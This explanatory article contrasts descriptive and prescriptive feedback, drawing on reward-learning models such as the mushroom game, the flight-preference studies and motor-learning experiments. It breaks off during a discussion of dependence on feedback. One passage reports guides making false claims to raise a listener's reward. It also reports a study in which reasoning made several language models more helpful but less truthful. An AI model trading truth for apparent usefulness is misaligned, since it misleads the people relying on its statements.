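# Descriptive and Prescriptive Feedback and What Each Teaches a Model

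## Two kinds of feedback: saying what happened and saying what to do

Feedback is information about an attempt that helps a learner do better. Teachers, coaches and editors give it to people, and developers give it to AI models as scores, written comments and lists of rules. Descriptive feedback states what the learner did, or what followed from it, and leaves the learner to work out what to change. Prescriptive feedback states what to do. Feedback shapes much of a language model's behaviour, and because the two kinds contain different information, a model that learns from one may develop different habits from a model that learns from the other.

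Suppose that a model has to summarize a medical trial. Researchers gave a new drug to 200 people with back pain and a placebo to 200 others. After twelve weeks 60% of the drug group had improved, against 45% of the placebo group, and the summary reports both figures. It omits that 60 people on the drug and 20 on the placebo had dropped out, and that both percentages count only the people who stayed. A reviewer who has read the trial could respond in any of these ways:

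| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| A score | "4 out of 10." |
| A description of the omission | "The summary leaves out the dropout rate." |
| A description of the effect | "A doctor who read this summary told a patient that six in ten people who start the drug get better." |
| A reason | "People often leave a trial because the treatment harms them or does nothing, so those who stay make it look better than it is." |
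| An instruction | "Add the dropout rate for each group." |
| A general rule | "Whenever you summarize a trial, state how many people entered each group and how many the analysis counted." |

The fault is realistic. Peters and Chin‐Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models and warned that such summaries may omit details that limit a study's conclusions. It is also serious. In the imagined trial, 84 of the 140 people who stayed on the drug improved, as did 81 of the 180 who stayed on the placebo. If nobody who left got better, the rates among everyone who started are 42% and 40.5%, and the drug's lead shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, explains that the people missing from an analysis are unlikely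 to resemble the rest, and that some are missing because the treatment harmed them. It adds that a difference between the groups in who is missing is an especially bad sign. The rule in the table is close to the checklist's item on reporting the numbers assigned, treated and analysed in each group.

The score is evaluative feedback, which conveys only how good the attempt was. A summary with the wrong dose in it could also get a 4. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of test tasks for AI agents that learn from written comments, criticizes numerical rewards in general for reducing everything a teacher wants to convey to one value. The sentences about the omission and about the doctor are descriptive feedback. The instruction and the rule are both prescriptive, but the instruction covers only this summary, while the rule covers every summary of a trial. A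 reason explains why one action is better or worse than another, and it can accompany descriptive or prescriptive feedback. Most real comments mix several of these ("Clear, but you left out the dropout rate, please add it"). A written comment on a particular attempt is usually called a critique, whatever it contains.

Unlike rules, descriptions also depend on the attempt. A reviewer has to read the summary to write "The summary leaves out the dropout rate." The reviewer could have written the general rule before the model started, and its wording would be the same for a model that already follows it.

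### Four distinctions that cut across this one

Praise and criticism can each be descriptive or prescriptive. "The summary gives the dropout rate for both groups" describes a strength, and "Keep the sentence about dropouts" is both an instruction and a compliment. Descriptive feedback tends to sound like criticism because people mostly describe faults.

The two kinds of feedback are also easy to confuse because descriptions are usually about the past and instructions about the future, and LLF-Bench sorts its comments partly on that basis. But "You should have given the dropout rate" is about the past and still states what to do. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) groups such sentences with commands, using the example of a robot's owner saying "You should have gone to the living room". A description can also be about the future, as in "Doctors who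 read this will overestimate the drug", which does not say what to do.

Descriptions can also be general, and coaches regularly use them to point out tendencies. In *Considerations for giving feedback on skill performance*, an excerpt from a handbook for sports coaches, Wrisberg gives the example of telling a long jumper that his foot landed slightly beyond the take-off board over the last five jumps. "Your last five summaries all left out the dropouts" is the same kind of description. An experiment that compares a general rule with a comment on one summary therefore changes both the kind of feedback and its breadth. If the rule works better, its breadth may be the cause.

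Comparisons of the two kinds of feedback are most likely to go wrong by confusing descriptions with reasons. A reason can accompany either kind. "Because the people who left may be the ones the drug harmed" fits after both "Add the dropout rate" and "The summary leaves out the dropout rate". In practice, people tend to give reasons more often with descriptions than with instructions. Sumers and colleagues, for instance, count explanations and problem-solving strategies as part of descriptive feedback. If a study compares explained descriptions with unexplained commands, the explanations could account for any advantage the descriptions show. The sentence about the doctor is a borderline case because it reports only what happened, but most readers will see at once why that was bad.

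### Why the border moves

The two terms come from coaching and from motor learning, the study of how people acquire skilled movements. *When is knowledge of performance (KP) superior to knowledge of results (KR)* (2021), a systematic review of 19 studies, traces the distinction to work by Newell and colleagues in 1985. Wrisberg says a coach can tell athletes either what the coach saw or what the coach thinks they need to do. His example is a basketball player who does not follow through on her jump shot. An experienced player knows what a follow-through feels like, so "You didn't follow through" is enough. A beginner may need to be told to flex her wrist more forcefully as she releases the ball.

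Likewise, to use "You left out the dropout rate" to improve a trial summary, the learner has to know that such a summary should include the figure and how to find or calculate it. A medical editor knows both, so the comment is as useful to her as an instruction. A student who has never heard of a dropout rate learns only that the text is missing one. The comment could even be approval if the task had been to write a ten-word headline, so the wording alone doesn't establish that the omission was a mistake.

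A large language model is usually more like the editor. Its training text contains many comments by editors, teachers and reviewers, often followed by the corrected version, so it tends to treat a description of a fault as a request to fix it. This makes pure description hard to study in models, because a capable model works out for itself what to change.

Researchers and teachers also draw the line between description and prescription in different places. KIN377 Course Website's *Augmented Feedback*, a university course page, gives "You moved your right foot too soon" as a typical description, but "too" implies a standard and therefore a correction (move it later). The 2021 review counts feedback as prescriptive if it gives the learner a target to compare the movement with, even when it contains no advice. "The summary gives one of the three figures the checklist asks for" would be prescriptive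 by that test, but its wording is descriptive because it only states what the learner did. Classifying comments by their wording at least lets us consider separately what the learner already knew.

Whether an instruction helps also depends on what the learner already knows. Wrisberg would tell a volleyball player to set the ball "softer and smoother" only once she knows that this means relaxing her hands and getting into position. Before that, she wouldn't know how to follow the instruction. The models that Peters and Chin‐Yee tested may have had a similar problem. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, asking for accuracy made the models about twice as likely to overgeneralize as asking for a simple summary. The request came before the attempt, so it was not feedback, and the figure alone does not explain why the request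 had this effect. But "be accurate" doesn't tell a model what to look for, such as dropouts.

AI research also uses "descriptive" in two other senses. Sumers and colleagues use it for statements of what is good or bad in the domain, such as "I think Yellow is bad", which a teacher sent to a player collecting coloured shapes. These statements need not mention anything the learner did. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, apply "descriptive" and "prescriptive" to the guidelines for people who label data. Labellers give their own view under descriptive guidelines and apply a single written standard under prescriptive ones.

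### How training changes a model

A language model contains many numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training changes these weights. In fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on chosen examples, such as trial reports paired with summaries that include the dropout figures. For each pair, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted summary more probable.

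Reinforcement learning does not need an example of the wanted summary. The model writes several attempts, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training program makes the attempts with higher scores more likely. The scores can only favour something the model has tried. If none of eight attempts mentions the dropouts, no way of scoring them will teach the model to do so.

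A fine-tuning example resembles an instruction to "write this", and a reward is evaluative feedback. Neither method has an obvious place for a description such as "The summary leaves out the dropout rate". The description has to be converted into something else, such as a rewritten summary or a lower score, or be used in training as text.

A comment can also influence a model without training. If a user types that the dropout rate is missing, the comment becomes part of the model's input, and the next version will probably include the figure. The model's weights don't change, so it may well make the same omission in a new conversation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through language, treats this difference in persistence as the main dividing line. A comment at the time of use improves one episode, while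 training affects all later ones. The survey also notes that training can discard much of a comment. Some methods keep the full text of a critique, while others reduce a judgment between two answers to a single number. The description, the instruction and the rule about the trial summary may then all become the same score, such as 4 out of 10.

### Performance, retention and transfer

A better second draft does not prove that the learner has learned anything. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of research on memory and movement, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" to mean what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and "learning" to mean relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Retention is how well the learner does the practised task later, after the feedback has stopped. Transfer is how well the learner does on different tasks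 or in different situations.

Learning and performance can each improve without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork retell an experiment from 1930 in which rats wandered a maze for ten days without reward and barely improved. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had received food all along, so they must have been learning the maze even though their performance barely changed. Wrisberg gives an example of performance improving without learning. An outfielder who hears "Keep the ball lower" after a throw will keep the next one lower, and may look better throw by throw without finding out how his movement affects the ball. When the coach stops giving instructions, his throws are likely to get worse again. The 2021 review therefore included only studies that tested people without feedback after practice.

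For the summarizing model, performance during training might be the quality of a draft it writes with the reviewer's comment in view. A test of retention would give the trained model trial reports without a comment. Weights do not fade with time as human memories do, but the model may lose what it learned when the comment is missing or after later training on something else. A test of transfer could use an opinion poll that only 8% of the people contacted answered. The word "dropout" doesn't appear in the poll, but the same problem arises because the people who are missing may differ from those who remain.

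This raises three questions about descriptive and prescriptive feedback. The first is which kind generalizes, so that comments on a few dozen trial summaries also improve summaries of new trials. The second is which kind transfers across contexts, from the trial to the poll, or from writing summaries to judging someone else's. The third is which kind encourages a model to follow rules without understanding them. A model that learned the rule without understanding why dropouts matter might add "no participants dropped out" to a summary of an experiment on cells in a dish, and then fail to mention the poll's missing 92%.

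## What a description and an instruction tell the learner: a formal model

How far a comment generalizes depends partly on how many later situations it is relevant to, and in a small enough world those situations can be counted. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) built such a world in *How to talk so AI will learn*. A guide who knows every mushroom's value may say one sentence to a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms. If the tourist will choose only once, with the guide present, an instruction such as "Take the spotted red mushroom" works best. If the tourist will go on to choose alone, it is better for the guide to describe what makes mushrooms valuable, as in "Green is worth +2".

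### The mushroom game

A mushroom's reward is the sum of two numbers, one for its colour and one for its texture:

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In symbols, R(a, w) = w · φ(a). Here a is a mushroom, φ(a) is a list of ones and zeros that records which of the six features it has, and w lists the value of each feature. The tourist can see the features but not their values.

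Each patch holds three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one of them. Nine mushrooms make 84 possible patches, all equally likely. The horizon, H, is the number of picks the tourist makes after hearing the guide's sentence. The first pick happens in a patch that the guide can see, and the other H − 1 happen in patches that nobody knows in advance. A sentence u therefore has a present value in the visible patch s, a future value, and a combined value:

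- U_present(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w), summed over the three mushrooms in the patch
- U_future(u) = the average of U_present over all 84 patches
- U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

The term π(a | u, s) is the probability that the tourist picks mushroom a after hearing u, so U is the average reward per pick. Only the visible patch counts at H = 1, but the future term dominates as H grows.

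The guide can choose from nine instructions, one for each mushroom. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because a policy specifies what to do in every situation, while an instruction does this only for patches that contain the named mushroom. A tourist who takes the guide literally picks that mushroom wherever it grows and otherwise picks at random. An instruction in this model is therefore closer to a very narrow rule than to a one-off request.

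A description gives one feature a value from −2 to +2. There are thirty possible descriptions, and many are false. The literal tourist believes the description, expects every other feature to be worth 0 on average, and usually picks the mushroom that then looks best. The probability of picking a mushroom is proportional to exp(3 × its expected reward), so the tourist is about 400 times as likely to pick a mushroom with an expected reward of 2 as one with an expected reward of 0.

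The guide's descriptions, such as "Green is worth +2", are descriptions of value. Its list doesn't include descriptions of what the learner did, such as "You picked the striped blue one", and the guide speaks before the first pick. In the medical-trial example, a description of value would be something like "Readers are better off knowing who is missing from the figures". The comment "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" has no counterpart in the game. The model applies to that kind of comment only to the extent that a learner can infer from it what the reviewer values.

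### A worked example

Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The instruction "Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 here. Its future value is lower, because any given mushroom grows in only 28 of the 84 patches. In the other 56, the tourist picks at random among the remaining eight kinds, whose average value is −1/8 (all nine values add up to 0). The future value of the instruction is therefore (28 × 1 − 56 × 1/8) / 84 = 0.25.

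"Green is worth +2" is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist picks at random and earns −0.67 on average. But 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. In the other 20 patches, the tourist picks at random among red and blue mushrooms, which average −1. A tourist who always picked green when it was available would earn (64 × 2 − 20 × 1) / 84 = 1.29 per patch, and occasional mistakes lower this to 1.28. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, got the same 1.28 for this message in an earlier version of the game that used shapes instead of textures. A tourist who knew all six values would earn 1.75.

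The same arithmetic for four true or obeyable sentences gives these average rewards per pick:

| Sentence | Visible patch (H = 1) | Unseen patches | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

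"Green is worth +2" overtakes the instruction at H = 3, even though it wastes the first pick. "Blue is worth −2" helps both now and later, so it beats the instruction at H = 2 and is the best of the four until green passes it at H = 5. The simulated guide in the 2022 paper moves in the same order, from pointing out the spotted red mushroom to saying that blue is bad and then that green is good. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a shorter first version of the model, that over all 84 starting patches, a guide with both kinds of sentence available uses only descriptions once H exceeds 2. A better-chosen instruction would not change this, because even the best one for unseen patches, "Take the spotted green mushroom", has a future value of only 0.75.

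The advantage of descriptions, though, comes more from their breadth than from the fact that they describe. None of the nine instructions is a general rule like "Take a green mushroom whenever there is one". A tourist who obeyed that rule would earn 1.29 per unseen patch, practically the same as one who heard "Green is worth +2". In the horizon result, each instruction covers one mushroom and each description covers a third of them, so the result doesn't show that descriptions generalize better than rules of equal scope.

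Once the learner has heard more than one sentence, values can still resolve conflicts that rules cannot. In a patch with a solid green mushroom and a spotted red one, "Take green mushrooms" and "Take spotted mushrooms" conflict. If the learner has instead heard "Green is worth +2" and "Spotted is worth +1", it can add up the value of each mushroom and choose the green one, which is worth 2 rather than 1. Sumers and colleagues modelled only single sentences, so they did not test this.

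### What the choice of words gives away

So far the tourist has taken the guide literally, but people usually infer more than the literal meaning. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and the mushroom model includes a listener who reasons this way.

This listener assumes that the guide chooses sentences for their usefulness, with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(u)). The number β measures how reliably the guide finds the best sentence. The listener then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

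P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

In words, a set of values becomes more believable if a guide who knew those values were true would have been likely to say this sentence in this patch. Take the instruction "Take the spotted red mushroom" in the patch above. The guide passed over a solid red mushroom that differs only in texture, so spots are probably worth more than a plain cap. The learner can use this in patches with no spotted red mushroom, for instance to choose a spotted green one over a solid green one. The guide also passed over the striped blue mushroom, but this is weaker evidence, because either the colour or the stripes could have been the reason. A summarizing model could use "Add the dropout rate" in the same way, to infer what a reviewer who picked out that figure cares about.

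The wording of an instruction can narrow the inference further. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, describe a customer who picks an expensive JetBlue flight. The customer said "the JetBlue flight" when they could have said "the expensive flight", so the airline probably mattered more than the price. From the choice alone, an assistant might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights.

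How widely to apply a sentence depends on H, which a real listener seldom knows. In a simulation, the shorter first version of the model had guides who cared only about the visible patch and listeners who assumed a longer horizon. These listeners read general lessons into remarks about one patch, and they did worse than literal listeners. The remedy is to infer H along with the values. Guides with a short horizon lean towards instructions and guides with a long one towards descriptions, so the form of the sentence is itself evidence. Suppose that 70% of guides who are thinking of one patch give an instruction, and 30% of guides who are thinking of many. A listener who began with even odds and hears an instruction should then put the odds at 7 to 3 that the guide meant only this patch. The listener does not have to decide, and can weight each reading by its probability:

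P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over the possible horizons

### What people told the tourists

To see whether people talk like the simulated guide, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 sentences in total. For each tourist, participants saw one patch and an itinerary showing that the tourist would go on to zero, one or three unknown patches (H = 1, 2 or 4). They then built an instruction or a description from drop-down menus. To even out the effort between the two, the researchers had cut the number of possible descriptions from thirty to sixteen.

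Participants preferred instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and 4, and nearly all used both. Most of the shift came between one patch and two. The result supports the model, but the experiment made the right answer fairly easy to see. The training pages told participants that a tourist who could not find the named mushroom would choose at random, and the button for descriptions read "Teach Them". People who have to guess how a learner will use their words might switch less clearly.

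The researchers gave the 2,772 sentences to simulated listeners and calculated how well each would do in unseen patches. Random picking earns 0 there, and picking with full knowledge earns 1.75. They also let each listener keep learning over 25 picks, with a noisy reward after each. Regret is the total reward the listener lost by not always picking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Reward per unseen patch | Regret after 25 picks |
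|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing, learns from experience only | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the sentence literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

One sentence reduced regret by between 16% and 22%, and every pragmatic listener did better than the literal one. In unseen patches, the listener that had to infer H did slightly better than the one that knew it, apparently because participants did not follow the theory exactly. The difference is only 0.01, though, and the listener that knew H had lower regret.

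The average combines two very different effects. Pragmatic inference raised the reward per unseen patch by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. Asking why the guide gave a sentence helps much more with instructions, because a description already states the value the listener wants to know, while an instruction leaves it to be inferred.

The literal listener also shows how following an instruction can go wrong. In 57% of cases, the instruction named a mushroom that was not the best one overall, such as the solid green. The literal listener learned quickly at first in these cases, because the instruction steered its early picks towards good mushrooms. But it kept picking solid green mushrooms after its own experience had shown that spotted green ones were probably better. The pragmatic listeners treated the instruction as evidence about values, so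 they could stop following it once they learned that another mushroom was better.

### When teachers can say anything

Drop-down menus force a choice that real teachers don't face. In an earlier study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers and colleagues let teachers type freely. The messages were also closer to actual feedback, because the teacher wrote them after watching an attempt. In each of 104 pairs, a learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. The teacher then sent chat messages, and the pair repeated this for ten rounds.

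An automatic classifier sorted the messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback ("Not a good move") appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback (mostly statements of value, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued") in 34%, and imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better") in 6%. Teachers began with descriptions and moved to praise and criticism as the learners improved. The researchers think imperatives were rare because, in this task, listing the best set of objects to collect takes more words than saying which features are good.

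They then built artificial learners that turn each message into a number for its tone and a list of the features it is about. The learners differ from the mushroom tourists in method, but they show clearly where the information goes:

- "Good job" is about everything the robot just collected, so the praise spreads over all those colours and shapes, including any bad ones.
- "Top left would have been better" is about the five objects in that corner, so the credit spreads over whatever happened to lie there.
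- "The light-blue squares are high valued" is about light-blue squares alone.

When the best of these learners received only one form of feedback, it reached 58% of the maximum score on new levels with descriptions, 50% with evaluations and 32% with imperatives. This order fits the mushroom model, since knowing which corner to go to on one level doesn't help on the next. But it is weak evidence about the forms themselves, because the teachers chose when to use each one and hardly ever chose imperatives. The learner was also built to lower its rating of every feature a message did not mention, which helped most with descriptions.

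### More options and a problem that stays the same

When a patch has three mushrooms, some description nearly always singles out a good one, so the guide loses little by describing instead of instructing. When Sumers and colleagues enlarged the patches to five, instructions did better relative to descriptions at short horizons. A writer choosing the next version of a summary has far more than five options, so an instruction such as "Add the dropout rate for each group" can save a lot of searching.

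*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case with many options in which the feedback does concern the learner's own attempt. The learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with |S| candidates for each step, and gets feedback after every try. The paper's measure of difficulty corresponds roughly to the number of tries needed. The last column assumes five steps with ten candidates each and ignores constant factors.

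| Feedback after each try | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | a constant | 1 |

If the feedback is only "wrong", the learner has to search through every possible chain. "Step 3 is the first mistake" is strictly descriptive feedback, and it lets the learner work out one step at a time, trying up to ten candidates for each. The correction is prescriptive and removes that search too, so here the instruction outperforms the description by a factor of |S|.

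The result differs from the mushroom case because Xu and colleagues' learner faces the same problem on every try. A correction to step 3 therefore stays useful until the end, whereas a named mushroom is on offer in only a third of later patches. Descriptions of value are more useful than corrections when situations vary, and less useful when the same situation keeps coming back. Xu and colleagues' ranking does not cover transfer, meaning whether the learner could then solve a different problem.

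### Choices that depend on each other, and words that need interpreting

In the mushroom game, a bad pick affects only its own reward, because the next patch is independent of it. In most tasks, earlier choices affect later ones. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), an artificial helper infers a person's goal from both actions and instructions in tasks with several steps, such as fetching keys to open doors. A language model estimates how likely a person with a given goal is to say a given sentence. The helper resolved ambiguous and incomplete commands far more accurately than one that took them literally, so pragmatic inference can work when choices are linked.

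The game also assumes that guide and tourist agree on what every word means. Lin and colleagues dropped this assumption by collecting 2,568 free-text messages from people telling an assistant which flights they wanted. Many messages mixed instruction with description. For example, "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and also suggests a lasting preference. The researchers trained their model to interpret such phrases from the data, and included a setting for how "nearsighted" a speaker is, meaning how much the speaker cares about this booking over later ones. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a way of naming a flight. It was tested on the 91 games in which people had communicated best, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary conversations. More recently, *Masked IRL* (2025) used a language model to infer which features matter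 from an ambiguous instruction and a demonstration, so that the learner can ignore the rest.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, relaxed both assumptions at once. People and an artificial learner played ten unfamiliar video games, some of them with written advice from an earlier player. The artificial learner judged each candidate set of rules by how well it explained what had happened on screen and by how likely a player who believed those rules would be to write the advice. A language model estimated that likelihood. With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial learner. Most of the advice described how the game works, and messages with details about how to win helped most. Advice did little for people in games that depend on quick reactions.

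### Guides who don't tell the whole truth

A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward has a reason to exaggerate. In the worked example, the false claim "Spotted is worth +2" raises the reward in the visible patch from 0.77 to 0.99, because a tourist who expects more from spots follows the hint more reliably. It also raises the reward in unseen patches slightly, from 0.56 to 0.64. Other false claims raise the reward in one patch but lower it in the rest. In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that a guide who considered only the visible patch made true claims about a third of the time. The listener earned 1.28 in that patch and 0.52 elsewhere. When the guide considered all nine options at once, it told the truth more often and the reward elsewhere rose to 0.95.

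The participants in the 2022 experiment hardly ever exaggerated, which explains why pragmatic inference made learning from descriptions slightly worse. Given a truthful "Spotted is worth +1", the listener treated +2 as a possible real value. However, the experiment may overstate people's honesty, because its attention checks excluded anyone who chose a feature's true value in fewer than seven of eight trials.

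In a follow-up, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that people weigh truth against usefulness by degrees rather than always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation of a software version of these experiments, lists the fitted weights on a scale from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only usefulness matters). People who weren't steered toward either had a weight of 0.55 when they could choose any sentence and 0.75 when they had to judge a given one. Language models make similar trade-offs when they play the guide. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) tested seven models and found that reasoning before answering made most of them more helpful and less truthful, although GPT-4 always told the truth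 when it could choose freely among the sentences.

Errors in a message can do as much damage as exaggeration. About 11% of the human messages that Colas and colleagues collected contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the artificial learner who received it did not touch the blocks in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times and could find out that they were harmless.

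## How people learn from the two kinds of feedback

The simulated tourists took in every sentence perfectly and remembered it. People mishear, forget and come to rely on help, so we need experiments to find out what they learn from each kind of feedback. We start with motor learning, one of the two fields the terms come from.

Researchers in that field first divide feedback by its subject. Knowledge of results is information about the outcome of a movement, such as "The dart landed four centimetres left of the bull's-eye". Knowledge of performance is information about the movement itself, such as the path of the throwing arm. Researchers divide only knowledge of performance into descriptive feedback ("Your elbow dropped as you threw") and prescriptive feedback ("Keep your elbow up"). The labels are a little misleading, because "four centimetres left" also describes what happened without saying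 what to do. In effect, the experiments compare a description of an outcome, a description of a movement and a prescription for a movement.

### Replays, results and corrections

For beginners, prescriptive knowledge of performance seems to work better than knowledge of results, which in turn works better than descriptive knowledge of performance. That is the ranking in *When is knowledge of performance (KP) superior to knowledge of results (KR)*, the systematic review of 19 studies. These are its counts for tasks in which the learner had to control more than one aspect of the movement, as in all but one of the studies:

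| Comparison | Favours knowledge of performance | Favours knowledge of results alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive knowledge of performance against knowledge of results | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Descriptive knowledge of performance against knowledge of results | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both, with the prescriptive kind, against knowledge of results | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, with the descriptive kind, against knowledge of results | 1 | 0 | 2 |

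Only the third row is statistically significant. In the comparison where all three studies favoured knowledge of results, that would happen one time in eight if the two kinds of feedback compared were equally good. The studies reported their data too inconsistently for the reviewers to average the effects, so the reviewers counted how many studies favoured each kind of feedback, and a trivial advantage counted as much as a large one. The median study had 41 participants and 100 practice attempts. The ranking of prescriptive above descriptive feedback is also indirect, since the review compares each with knowledge of results, not with each other.

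Nunes, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *Descriptive versus prescriptive feedback in the learning of golf putting*, directly compared the two kinds of feedback in 36 people aged 60 to 80. One group heard how to correct its errors on the next stroke, another watched video replays of its strokes, and a third received both. Everyone made 120 practice putts and then took retention and transfer tests. The two groups that heard corrections putted closer to the target and more consistently than the group that only watched replays. Nunes (2015), in *Efeito do conhecimento de performance autocontrolado na aquisição de uma habilidade motora*, a doctoral thesis that appears to report the same experiment, adds that people putted from 2.20 metres over two sessions. The groups also differed in how far they swung the club back and forward, so the corrections apparently changed people's movements as well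 as their accuracy.

But a replay is an unusual kind of description because it shows the grip, the stance, the swing and the golfer's shoes, and leaves the learner to decide which of them matters. Someone who says "Your backswing was very short" is also describing the swing, but has picked out the part worth noticing.

An older experiment on the overarm throw separates these two things. Kernodle (1988), in *The Relative Effects of Four Types of Information Presentation*, compared knowledge of results, videotaped replay, cues that focused attention on the relevant part of the movement, and instructions for correcting errors. A cue might be "Watch your hips", which tells learners where to look but not how to throw. Judges rated the form of the learners who received instructions highest. Those who received cues came next, significantly ahead of the replay and knowledge-of-results groups, which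 did not differ significantly from each other. Distance thrown showed a similar trend but no significant differences. Kernodle concluded that replay works only if learners can identify what is relevant in it.

So "descriptive" feedback is weak in this literature partly because it is unselective. A reviewer who writes "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" has already found the fault, so the comment is closer to a replay with a cue. The written equivalent of a bare replay would be handing the summary back and asking the writer to read it again.

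Kernodle's result also shows how much the review's counting method can hide. The review cites what seems to be the published version of this experiment as a case where knowledge of results worked better than a replay, but the dissertation found no reliable difference between them in throwing form. The evidence that prescriptive feedback helps beginners more than a bare replay is fairly good, but the evidence that describing a movement is worse than reporting its outcome is much weaker.

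### What a beginner cannot work out

The usual explanation starts from how many things the learner could change. Someone learning to slide a lever to a mark can change only how far they slide it, so "two centimetres too far" is enough for them to correct the error. A gymnast who learns that a vault went badly could change the run-up, the take-off, the position of the hands or the timing of any of these, and can't tell which from the outcome alone.

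The reviewers picture learning as a search through possible movements. A prescription directs the learner towards movements that are likely to be good. Knowing the outcome at least lets the learner judge whether the last try was better or worse than the one before, so trial and error can work. A description of the movement alone does neither for a beginner, who may not know whether a bent elbow is good, bad or irrelevant. The reviewers call this account speculation, since none of the 19 studies tested it directly, but it fits the throwing experiment, in which a cue removed part of the search and an instruction removed more.

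Gentile had proposed a different explanation in 1972, that the better kind of feedback depends on the goal of the task. Feedback about the movement should work better when the movement is itself the goal, as in gymnastics, and feedback about the outcome when the goal is to hit a target. The review did not support this. In six of the seven studies of prescriptive feedback on tasks with an outside target, feedback about the movement still worked better, and the seventh had mixed results.

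Unlike beginners, experts are expected by the reviewers to gain more from knowing the outcome and seeing how they moved. Skilled performers have already found movements that work for their own bodies, and a coach's general template may be worse than what they do now. The 19 studies can't confirm this prediction, because 18 recruited beginners and the other recruited people of intermediate skill.

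Coaches of elite athletes give descriptive feedback on some occasions and prescriptive feedback on others. In *Examining the Knowledge, Use, and Reception of Verbal Coach Feedback*, Mason (2020) observed coaches in Australian Rules football. Their feedback was mostly positive and descriptive in video meetings with individual players. During matches over a whole season, it was mostly negative, prescriptive and controlling, which is roughly what the mushroom model predicts for a speaker thinking only of the next move. Eight coaches Mason interviewed had talked about letting athletes find their own solutions, so coaches' beliefs about feedback don't reliably predict what they do under pressure.

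A week after the video meetings, Mason also asked players what they remembered. They failed to recall up to 94% of the feedback. This does not prove that the meetings were useless, since a player may change a habit without remembering the conversation that prompted it, and the study included only six pairs of coaches and players. But when players forget that much, the form of a comment may matter less than whether they remember it at all.

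### Dependence on feedback

Wrisberg's outfielder was likely to throw worse once his coach stopped giving instructions. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984 that frequent feedback carries this risk in general, an idea known as the guidance hypothesis. Feedback after every attempt steers people towards the target and raises their practice scores, but they come to rely on it and attend less to their own senses, so their retention can fall.

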